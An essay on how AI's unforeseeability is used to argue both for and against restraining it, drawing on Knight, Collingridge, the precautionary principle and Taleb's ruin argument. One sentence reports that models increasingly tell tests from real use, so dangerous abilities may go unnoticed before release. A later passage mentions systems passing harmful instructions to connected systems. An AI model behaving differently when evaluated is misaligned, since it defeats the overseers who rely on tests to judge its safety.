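# How Unpredictability Is Used to Argue Both for and against Restraining AI

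## The shared premise and the two conclusions drawn from it

Many people who disagree about whether to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) agree that nobody can foresee what it will do. The strong form of this claim, radical unforeseeability, is that nobody can list the important effects of AI in advance or put reliable probabilities on them. Some conclude that regulation would be premature and would misfire, while others conclude that developers should slow down or stop.

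Accelerationists hold that AI development should proceed quickly, with few prior restraints. Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, took this view when he wrote that no one can predict the longer-term outcomes of such a radical technology, and that society should "take the plunge". Precautionists hold that developers should slow, limit or stop their work until they have done more to show that it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, took this position when he left Google in 2023. He told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

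The accelerationist argument runs as follows:

1. AI is radically unforeseeable.
2. Rules that lawmakers write before anyone knows a technology's effects usually do more harm than they prevent, and people can deal with the technology's own harms as these appear.
3. So governments should not regulate AI yet.

The precautionist argument has the same opening:

1. AI is radically unforeseeable.
2. Some of the effects nobody has foreseen may be too grave to repair, whereas benefits that arrive late are still benefits.
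3. So developers should hold back until somebody has shown that AI is safe.

Both arguments start from the premise that AI is unpredictable, and they reach opposite conclusions because their second premises differ. Each second premise depends on knowing something, either how early rules tend to turn out or how bad the surprises could be. Anyone who believes in radical unforeseeability therefore has to explain how they know it.

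### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

"Unforeseeable" covers several degrees of not knowing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, whether by calculation or from past statistics. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, where people may know what could happen but not the odds.

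AI presents both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. A firm that ran the same agent on similar code could put the chance of its missing a given flaw at 23 percent, which is a risk. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in the long run is uncertain in this sense, because the possible outcomes are easy to name but there is no series of earlier contests from which to estimate their odds.

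Ignorance goes further, because nobody has even listed the outcomes. Stirling, a science policy researcher writing in *Nature* in 2010, described it as the state where "we don't know what we don't know". One of his examples of surprise is halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. For AI, we can only point to where such surprises may lie. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the prospect that AI systems that now work in isolation will start to interact across networks, and nobody has a complete list of what could follow.

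Radical unforeseeability combines ignorance about some outcomes with Knightian uncertainty about the rest. It is too strong a description of everything AI does, because engineers routinely measure failure rates. But Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap": a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. The 23 percent is therefore a measurable risk only within the competition, and the uncertainty outside it is closer to Knightian.

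### Why not knowing favours neither side

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that society can either go ahead with AI or hold back, and that AI will turn out either benign or harmful.

| | AI turns out benign | AI turns out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −80 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that AI turns out harmful, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 80*p* on average and holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*). Going ahead is better when *p* is below 9/17, or about 53 percent. Someone who cannot put any number on *p* cannot tell which choice is better.

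Stirling mentions three rules for choosing without probabilities. If society picks the option with the best possible outcome, it goes ahead, because 100 beats 10. If it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, it holds back, because 0 beats −80. The third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what one got and the best one could have got in the same circumstances. That regret is 80 for going ahead and 90 for holding back, so this rule favours going ahead. If the −80 were −100, it would favour holding back. In each case the answer depends on the choice of rule or the size of the payoffs, and the claim that nobody can foresee AI determines neither. The table also assumes that somebody has listed the outcomes. Under ignorance some columns are missing, and anyone who says the missing columns favour one option is claiming to know something about them.

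Something similar happens in fields with far more data than AI has. Stirling looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, but their results differed from one another by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

Knight did not argue that uncertainty calls for either boldness or caution. He wrote that for someone dealing with a single case in isolation, it is "a matter of practical indifference whether the uncertainty is measurable or not", because people act on their best estimate either way. He added that a sensible person will hardly ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except for a decision that puts their whole fortune or life at stake. Precautionists think that decisions about AI may be of this kind for everyone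 at once, and most accelerationists think they are not. The two sides disagree about the stakes, and could still disagree if both were fully confident in their forecasts.

### Three things that may be unforeseeable

People in this debate also move, often without noticing, between three different things that nobody can foresee.

One kind of unpredictability concerns what AI systems will do. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Models can also tell a test from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Precautionists rely most on this kind of unpredictability, since a developer who cannot predict what a system will do cannot vouch for it.

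AI's effect on society is also unpredictable. A tool could behave exactly as its makers intended and still change the labour market in ways they never considered. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Their early evidence, from before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Accelerationists appeal to the benefits that nobody could have foreseen, and precautionists to the harms.

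The last unknown is what a rule will do, and accelerationists like to cite this one most. They use Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people to explain why early rules go wrong. Milder versions of the worry are common among people who favour regulation. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), a paper mainly about quantum technology, criticises frameworks like the European Union's AI Act for relying on fixed categories, as though lawmakers could define and contain risk in advance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate activity in cyberspace as a warning about over-extension. But it also argues that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. This helps the case for regulation, because lawmakers who extend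 a familiar rule to a familiar activity have some experience to go on.

Unpredictability in one of these places does not imply unpredictability in the others. Someone can have no idea what the next model will be able to do and still predict fairly well what will happen if the law requires companies to report accidents, or the reverse. And if society is too complex for lawmakers to foresee what a rule will do, then nobody can foresee what will happen without the rule either, so that complexity gives no reason to prefer having no rule.

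### The Collingridge dilemma

Both camps also have to say when control should begin. The usual starting point for that question is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

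*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology's early designs keep changing, and its effects only show once companies have built it, sold it widely and given people reason to arrange their lives around it. By then, many of those people have an interest in keeping things as they are. The problem is worse because the benefits tend to arrive at once and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on everybody. For example, car makers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

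Accelerationists argue from the early half of the dilemma that control should wait because nobody yet knows enough about AI's harms to justify it. Precautionists argue from the late half that by the time anybody knows enough, it will be too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes close to the precautionist position when it warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last indefinitely. It adds that inaction now would be extremely harmful if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, which it considers uncertain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts the point in terms of feedback, arguing that an overseer who learns of a problem only after it is too late to change course does not have control in any useful sense.

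Each camp should address the part of the problem it leaves out. An accelerationist who wants to wait for evidence should say who will be able to act on it once large companies and their customers depend on the technology. A precautionist who wants to act now should say which harms the first rules are meant to prevent, given that nobody can foresee them. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" to cover both problems. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

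The historical record shows that the dilemma is real but not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well over the past several decades. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with air pollution from combustion, or when engineers could build precautions into the equipment and its operators' routines, as in civil aviation. They have struggled more with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI closely fits the last description and partly fits the other two, so past successes offer only modest comfort. Regulation also often came after the damage had begun, which works only if the damage can still be brought under control.

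*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that he did not see it as a reason to give up. He wanted decisions about technology to be "corrigible", or easy to correct if they prove mistaken. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. They list some of his proposals for making decisions corrigible, such as keeping several technical options open so that a society does not depend on one, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error. On this view, the timing of control matters less than whether a society can still correct its decisions, and this applies to laws as well as technologies.

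### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn uncertainty into a rule for action. It is a family of rules, and the most quoted is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. The declaration predates modern AI and concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

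This is a weak version of the principle. It rules out only one excuse for delay, that the science is unsettled, and lets governments decide which measures are worth their cost. If it is right, accelerationists cannot conclude that AI should not be regulated just because "nobody knows". But precautionists cannot conclude from it that AI should be held back either, because a government could follow it fully and still find that no available measure was cost-effective. According to Principle 11 of the same declaration, environmental standards that suit some countries may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others.

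Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, cites the Wingspread Declaration, under which the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". An AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before going ahead, and would have to wait if nobody could show whether it was. A strong version does lead to the precautionist conclusion, but it does so by assuming that inconclusive evidence should count against the developer, and that assumption needs its own defence.

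The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the defence fails. According to Ethics Unwrapped, he argues that the precautionary principle is vague about how much precaution is enough, and incoherent because it doesn't account for the harm precaution can do. A rule that keeps a useful AI system off the market may deprive society of a vaccine. If every activity that threatens serious harm must first be shown to be safe, then so must regulation, and the principle forbids both the technology and the restraint.

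Radical unforeseeability also makes the precautionary principle harder to apply. In most formulations, Ethics Unwrapped notes, the principle applies only when there is a threat of serious damage and scientific knowledge of that threat has reached some minimum level. Without a minimum, the principle would apply to any new technology. The less predictable AI is, the harder it is to reach that level. Precautionists therefore need to know at least what kind of harm to fear, even if they cannot say how it would come about or how likely it is. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors try to meet this need in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) by reserving the principle for threats of ruin, meaning losses from which the whole system could never recover.

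## Taleb's argument: unknown dangers and the risk of ruin

The precautionist argument depends on the premise that some surprises could do irreparable harm. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) tried to support that premise mathematically in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is a former trader best known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare, unexpected events whose effects outweigh those of ordinary ones. He wrote the paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. The paper's main example is genetically modified crops, but some people who want to restrain AI have since borrowed its reasoning.

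Taleb and colleagues start from a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires anyone proposing an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Critics usually complain that such a rule would stop almost everything. Taleb and colleagues respond by applying it only to threats of ruin, such as human extinction, and leaving other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Local harm and systemic ruin

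A local harm stays where it happens. If a bridge collapses, engineers can find out why and build the next one better. Past data usually allow a fair estimate of how often such accidents occur, and a wrong estimate can lead to only limited damage. A systemic harm spreads through the connections between people, firms or ecosystems, and it amounts to ruin if the whole system can never recover.

In probability theory, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a level at which a process stops for good. A gambler who has lost half his money can win it back, but one who has lost all of it can't place another bet, however good that bet would have been. Taleb and colleagues add that losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because after a partial loss somebody is left to rebuild.

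Averages can hide an absorbing barrier, a loss from which there is no recovery. In a game that doubles a player's fortune 90 percent of the time and wipes it out the other 10 percent, each round raises the fortune by 80 percent on average, so playing any single round would pass a cost-benefit test. But a player who stakes everything each time has an 88 percent chance of having nothing after 20 rounds. The average is high only because the other 12 percent of players end up with enormous sums.

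### Why small risks of ruin add up

Suppose that an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each time somebody does it, and that the occasions are independent of one another. The chance of surviving one occasion is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent after 1,000 exposures, 63 percent after 10,000, and above 99 percent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. Each exposure may look reasonable by itself, but the same reasons would justify the next one, so the habit of accepting such risks has to be judged as a whole.

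That is a good point about habits, but "inevitable" is too strong. The total risk approaches certainty only if the risk per exposure doesn't shrink quickly. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with each exposure, perhaps because people learned from near misses, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000. A society that took the risk once and then stopped would face only the initial 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin. The formula is most worrying for a society that repeats a dangerous activity without making it safer, or that approves many different small risks of ruin, judging each one separately.

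By the same arithmetic, a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. A technology with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin per use has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 uses without ruin. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, we would need to see about 30,000 uses without ruin. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on a clean record to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. People can wait for accidents and learn from them when the harm is local, but evidence from ruin would arrive too late to help anyone.

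They do accept very long track records as evidence of safety. Nature has gone through trillions of small variations over three billion years without ending life on Earth, so they treat the risk from any ordinary variation as practically zero. This is their answer to the joke that a precautionary person would be afraid to scratch their nose in case it set off a chain of events that destroyed the planet.

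### Fat tails and the four quadrants

Whether ruin is a realistic possibility depends partly on how extreme events are distributed. Human weight has thin tails. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person can't change the total weight of a large crowd by much. Wealth has fat tails, meaning that rare extremes dominate the total. For example, one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

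Taleb and colleagues distinguish fat tails from thin ones by whether the distribution is subexponential. Let *S* be the sum of several independent losses from the same distribution, and *M* the largest of them. The distribution is subexponential if the ratio P(*S* > *x*) / P(*M* > *x*) approaches 1 as *x* becomes very large. An enormous total loss then almost always comes from a single enormous loss. With thin tails, like those of the normal distribution, it usually comes from several fairly large losses together. When tails are fat, people can therefore learn little about the worst year from many ordinary ones.

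Connections between the parts of a system tend to make its tails fatter. Many small independent shocks largely cancel out, but connected parts can fail together. The authors cite the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Data from the 1980s onwards looked stable enough to reassure anyone who relied on them, and economists called the period "the great moderation", but financial firms were growing more dependent on one another.

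Combining the two distinctions gives four quadrants, and the precautionary principle applies in only one of them.

| | Exposure is local | Exposure is systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: precautionary principle applies |

Precautionists who want to use the argument for AI have to show that AI belongs in quadrant IV.

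Scientists can place something in a quadrant without forecasting a particular disaster. Taleb and colleagues claim that scientists can reliably tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how harm could travel through a system, even if they cannot say what the harm would be. A doctor might know that a new virus spreads through the air before anyone falls ill, and conclude that it could reach every country. The doctor could reach this conclusion without knowing what the virus does to the body.

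The authors are sceptical about forecasts of events, but they claim to know something about the structure of the danger and argue for caution on that basis. Taleb acknowledges in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a reply to critics, that opponents can dispute this claim. He would accept as rational an objection showing that the tails in some field are thin or that its harms do not spread. He dismisses the objection that there would be no progress without risk, because in his view almost all new technologies fail and the survivors give a misleading picture of the rest.

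### Why more uncertainty can mean more ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that the unreliability of climate models is a reason for governments to act without waiting for better ones, though people who distrust the models often conclude that governments should wait. If a model is unreliable, the range of possible outcomes is wider than the model suggests, which makes ruin more likely. Very good outcomes also become more likely, but they cannot bring back a system that has already collapsed.

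Suppose ruin lies 8 units below the average outcome, and the spread of outcomes grows from 1 unit to 1.5 while the average stays the same. How much the risk of ruin rises depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. The table compares a normal distribution, which has thin tails, with a Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard example of fat tails.

| | Chance of ruin, spread of 1 | Chance of ruin, spread of 1.5 |
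|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Student *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.2% | 0.6% |

In the normal case, the chance of ruin grows by a factor of nearly 80 million but is still only about 1 in 20 million. This matches the paper's point that with thin tails, a rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ would be nothing to worry about. In the fat-tailed case, the chance only triples, but it was already alarmingly high.

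A technology that widens the spread may also raise the average, and this benefit can offset the added danger if it is large compared with the uncertainty that comes with it. In this example, the average would have to rise by 4 units. Ruin would then lie 12 units below the average, and 12 divided by 1.5 is 8, which restores the original odds.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Even before the uncertainty is widened, the chance of ruin is more than a trillion times higher with fat tails than with thin ones. There is no long record of civilisational collapses to show which distribution is right, so the case for fat tails has to rest on reasoning about connections. If that reasoning is wrong and the tails are thin, the extra uncertainty hardly matters.

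More uncertainty makes ruin more likely here because the average outcome is on the safe side of the barrier. If the average were 1 unit on the wrong side, the chance of ruin would be 84 percent, and widening the spread by half would reduce it to about 75 percent. Someone who expects a technology to cause ruin should therefore be somewhat reassured by doubts about their own model. The argument is most persuasive to people who expect things to go well but are not sure.

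Read later applied the reasoning to climate policy in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He writes that if sceptics are right that climate models are unreliable, they should favour precaution more strongly, since an unreliable model can understate the danger as easily as overstate it. He limits the claim to cases with a fairly small upside and an open-ended downside. Many accelerationists would say that AI has an open-ended upside, and Taleb has praised ventures with limited losses and open-ended gains.

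### Modified crops, nuclear power and top-down design

Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops but tolerate small-scale nuclear power, even though nuclear power frightens many people more. They reason that an accident at a single plant does damage that scientists have studied extensively and that is far from global. Small doses also do disproportionately little harm. Someone who falls ten metres suffers far more than ten times the injury of a one-metre fall, and Taleb and colleagues argue that anything fragile that has survived for long must respond to stress this way, because otherwise small knocks would have worn it out. Governments can therefore weigh the harms and benefits of a modest amount of nuclear power. In large quantities it too would fall under the precautionary principle, and waste that remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years worries them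 more than most pollution. Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him for lecturing in 2011.

Genetically modified crops can spread by themselves and breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also plant them over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90 percent of the corn and 94 percent of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, and corn is in a large share of processed food. Traditional breeders changed plants too, but slowly and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety tended to die out before it spread far. Taleb and his coauthors argue that an engineered plant skips this long trial and reaches everyone at once.

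Biologists and science writers have attacked this part of the paper most. The Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site, objected in *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) that "GMO" is not a coherent category of risk, and noted that the paper had not gone through peer review. Steven Novella, writing on the sceptics' website The NESS (2014), found the mathematics rigorous but too absolute, and the biology naive.

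Taleb and his co-authors anticipated critics who would ask whether they were biologists. They reply that nobody asks an expert on the odds of roulette whether he is a carpenter. But the expert can ignore carpentry only because everyone already knows how the wheel behaves. Whether a gene will spread from a field, and whether it will do damage if it does, are questions about plants. Probability theory can show what follows if a crop belongs in quadrant IV, but it can't establish that the crop belongs there.

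Antibiotics illustrate the difficulty. Taleb and his co-authors say that antibiotics fall outside the precautionary principle as long as their use remains local in scale. But an appendix to their paper lists drug-resistant bacteria among the unintended effects of antibiotics, and resistant bacteria do not stay local. A technology may look like a quadrant III risk for decades before anyone notices how its effects spread.

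The case against modified crops draws on a general distrust of top-down design. Taleb and colleagues argue that engineers plan for the conditions they expect, and that a complex environment will always produce unexpected ones. They cite an attempt to modernise air traffic control that cost $3 billion to $6 billion and ended without changing any part of the system, because nobody could evaluate the risks of introducing the changes. They prefer small changes tested in the real world, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them.

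Friedrich Hayek distrusted central planners for a similar reason. Accelerationists usually apply this distrust to regulators, while Taleb and his co-authors apply it to companies that put one engineered product everywhere, as well as to governments that try to manage the result.

They defend government obstruction and inaction as ways to stop people from gambling with ruin, but they call it dangerous for governments to prevent harm by adding another intervention. If a risk is not systemic, they write, overreacting to it is like having dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. Even against a systemic risk, a measure aimed at one threat will almost certainly have unintended effects, and it may create a new systemic risk. They would rather remove the activity that causes the danger, or put up barriers so that a failure in one place cannot spread.

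The paper therefore supports stopping an activity more readily than supervising it through elaborate rules. In practice, however, removing is hard to separate from adding, because a barrier is itself a new structure, and a ban needs inspectors, penalties and usually some agreement with other countries. The paper does allow measures whose global effects scientists have carefully evaluated, but a government facing an unfamiliar technology may not be able to evaluate them in time.

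### Whether ruin has infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody recovers from ruin, but they also make the stronger claim that its harm is effectively infinite. They measure a harm by how much it destroys and for how long, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite, and since gains are finite, no benefit can compensate. Even if our best estimate of the probability is zero, a little doubt about that estimate leaves some chance of ruin, so the expected harm is still infinite.

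This premise is hard to reconcile with the authors' own formula. If humanity faces a small constant risk of ruin from other causes, it will not last forever anyway. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would survive for another 10,000 years on average. Extinction today would take away those 10,000 years, a huge but finite loss.

The measure also counts too many things as infinite, since even a minor harm adds up to infinity if it lasts forever. In his post for The NESS, Novella asked whether the reasoning would cover any permanent harm, however small. Taleb and his co-authors can reply that they care only about harms that spread through the whole system, but then spread, rather than infinite harm, distinguishes ruin. Benefits may be permanent too. In a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2015), one contributor doubted that the benefits of modified crops had to be finite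 if the costs were not.

A deeper objection is that the argument resembles Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. Critics answered that there could be a jealous god who punishes exactly those believers, and that if this has any probability at all, believing also risks an infinite loss.

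Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft about climate policy, describes the same problem with ruin. High emissions might lead to catastrophe. But cuts in emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. That is very unlikely, but if ruin is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes a policy's expected harm infinite. Both policies then have infinite expected harm, so comparing them on that basis can't show which is better. The Stream, an online magazine, made a cruder version of this argument against Taleb, saying his reasoning would demand drastic action against an alien invasion for which nobody has any evidence.

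Rendall thinks the argument can work without treating ruin as infinitely bad. Suppose the harm from ruin would be a million times a technology's benefit. Going ahead then makes sense only if the chance of ruin is below about one in a million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is a hundred times the benefit, and society should refuse. If it is one in a trillion, the expected harm is a millionth of the benefit, and refusing would be foolish. Novella reached a similar view without the arithmetic. He would accept a trillion-to-one chance that an experiment would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, although he agreed that society should have essentially no tolerance for real risks of ruin.

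If the loss is finite, the argument still holds, but it loses one of its main advantages, which is that people can ignore probabilities. In the example, the right choice is to stop if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and to go ahead if it is 1 in 100 million, so someone who cannot tell these risks apart cannot tell what to do. Multiplying a small made-up probability by a large made-up loss can justify almost anything. Climateer Investing's *Probability* (2013), a repost from another blog, calls beliefs that rest on huge stakes and tiny odds "Pascal's scams". It considers the versions with large but finite stakes worse than the infinite one, because the information behind the odds is so poor.

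Rendall's example of a homeowner with two advisers partly answers this. One adviser puts the chance of a fire in the coming year at 1 in 10,000, and the other at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first adviser is right, so the weighted chance of a fire is 4.6 in 10,000. If insurance would be worth $500,000 after a fire, it is worth about $230 a year now, and a policy that costs $200 is a good buy. If the first adviser were certainly right, the policy would be worth only $50. When experts disagree and the possible loss is large, the more pessimistic expert deserves more influence over the decision than their chance of being right would suggest.

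This explains why disagreement can be a reason for caution, but only if the pessimist has a case. Rendall would limit the argument to threats with a well-understood causal mechanism, where we have good reason to think that acting is more dangerous than abstaining. He counts runaway climate change and nuclear war among the few that qualify. For those few, he favours a flat prohibition, because people who weigh each case separately may take such gambles too lightly. Taleb and his co-authors recommend something similar, but for quite different reasons.

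### Sunstein's objection and the authors' reply

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), a law review article, sets out in full Cass Sunstein's charge that the principle is incoherent. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version rules out even doing nothing, since inaction carries risks of the same kind.

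His examples come from ordinary regulation. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but keeps useful drugs from patients who will die without them. A ban on nuclear power may increase fossil fuel use and so worsen global warming. Limits on genetic modification may keep "golden rice", a variety that carries a precursor of vitamin A, from people in poor countries. When the American government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic.

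Sunstein argues that people find the principle useful only because they look at some risks and overlook others. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to believe that nature is benign. But he thinks a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention." He also thinks a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion harm makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic, and that exception covers the cases Taleb and his co-authors care about.

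Taleb and colleagues reply that the charge of paralysis rests on confusing local harm with ruin. People risk their lives every day when they cross the road, but they look first, and one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. A principle that covers only ruin leaves people free to take that kind of risk, and it leaves most of Sunstein's examples, including arsenic and new medicines, to cost-benefit analysis. They answer the remark about benign nature by saying that they trust nature because it has survived for so long, not because it is kind.

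They are harsher about golden rice. They compare the appeal to famine with urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point to safer ways to provide vitamin A, such as adding it to ordinary food. This is a fair reply whenever a safer alternative exists. It also answers most of Sunstein's points about the drawbacks of precaution, since those drawbacks, unlike ruin, are usually local.

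The reply doesn't help when there is a risk of ruin on both sides. Taleb and his co-authors would apply the principle to large-scale nuclear power, and Read applies it to greenhouse gases. If the world had to choose between a great deal of nuclear power and a great deal of coal, the principle would forbid both. Taleb and his co-authors suggest spreading our effects on the planet over many unrelated sources of harm. That might avoid this particular choice, but a third option may not always be available.

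In his climate essay, Read responds to the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Staying at home to avoid traffic would not be cautious, he writes, because never going out carries other serious risks. We have to ask what is precautious "on balance". That is sensible, but it requires giving up the premise that ruin does infinite harm, because two infinite harms cannot be balanced against each other. It also requires some idea of which danger is more likely. Read accepts that everyday risks are partly calculable, but he thinks people make most such decisions using rules of thumb, values and evidence they cannot quantify. If two careful people weigh that evidence differently, the principle cannot settle their disagreement.

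A simple repair would be to choose whichever option has the smaller chance of ruin. Suppose developing a technology carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, while doing without it carries a 1-in-1,000 chance because the technology would have helped prevent a devastating pandemic. The repaired rule favours development in this case. It would favour abstaining if the figures were reversed, and neither option if nobody could compare the two chances.

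Taleb and his co-authors would break the tie by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the change. This is reasonable for an ecosystem that has survived for millions of years, because that record is long enough to count as evidence. It is less convincing for modern society, which has lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. By Taleb's own standard, that record is far too short to show that carrying on as we are is safe. Where abstaining would leave such a danger in place, those who want to abstain also need evidence.

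## How advocates of caution apply the argument to AI

Taleb and colleagues worked through the ruin argument only for genetically modified crops and nuclear power, so advocates of caution who apply it to AI are extending it. The project page for *The Precautionary Principle* encourages this by describing the principle as "not limited to" modified crops.

Taleb's own recent warnings about AI have been about financial losses, not human ruin. Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* reports that he called bankruptcies probable in parts of the software industry at a Miami event in February 2026. The host was Universa Investments, a fund he advises that protects clients against market crashes. In a Bloomberg interview that month, he said the market overestimates how long today's AI leaders will last, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End*. He had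 made a similar point in October 2024, when, according to investingLive's *Taleb spoke with Bloomberg TV ICYMI*, he compared the leading AI companies to AltaVista, a search engine that lost out to Google. Investors can lose everything in such a crash, but other people can still start new companies afterwards.

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) brings Taleb's ideas closer to the precautionist case. He uses "algorithmic black swans" for unexpected, extreme harms from the wide adoption of unsafe AI, such as the failure of a system that controls critical infrastructure. But his examples of black swans from other fields are the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and humanity survived all of them. A black swan need not be ruinous, so precautionists have to show more than that AI could cause unexpected, extreme harm.

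### Whether AI meets the conditions for ruin

The ruin paper lists features that separate ordinary risks from those that call for precaution. Four matter most for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day): harm spreads through the whole system, the technology is engineered rather than evolved, it has no long record of safety, and the damage is irreversible.

AI could spread harm in two ways. The first resembles the monoculture that Taleb and colleagues describe in the nineteenth-century potato famine, when a single disease could destroy the harvest because farmers depended on one crop with little variety. If thousands of companies build products on the same AI model, they all inherit its flaws. The second is contagion, as when a system passes harmful instructions to connected systems. Researchers can study both without knowing what the harm will be. In *The ecology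 of AI risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Some uses of AI, however, don't expose the whole system to harm. A model that reads X-rays on one hospital's own computers is more like a small nuclear plant, which Taleb and colleagues would leave to ordinary risk management.

AI is less clearly "engineered" in the paper's sense, because developers choose the training method but an automatic process of trial and error produces the model's inner workings. The paper also praises the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps as successes of a more evolutionary kind of engineering, in which people make small changes and test them in the real world. Accelerationists could say that AI companies do the same when they release one model after another. But a company can give a new model to all its customers on the same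 day, whereas traditional crop varieties spread slowly. A slow, staged release would remove much of this difference.

AI lacks a long track record. The paper's standard for a reassuring record is the billions of years that life has survived, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. People have used chatbots an enormous number of times since then without ruin, but most of that use involved weaker models than the ones that worry precautionists. Almost every modern technology also lacks such a record, so the lack matters only if there is some other reason to think that ruin is possible.

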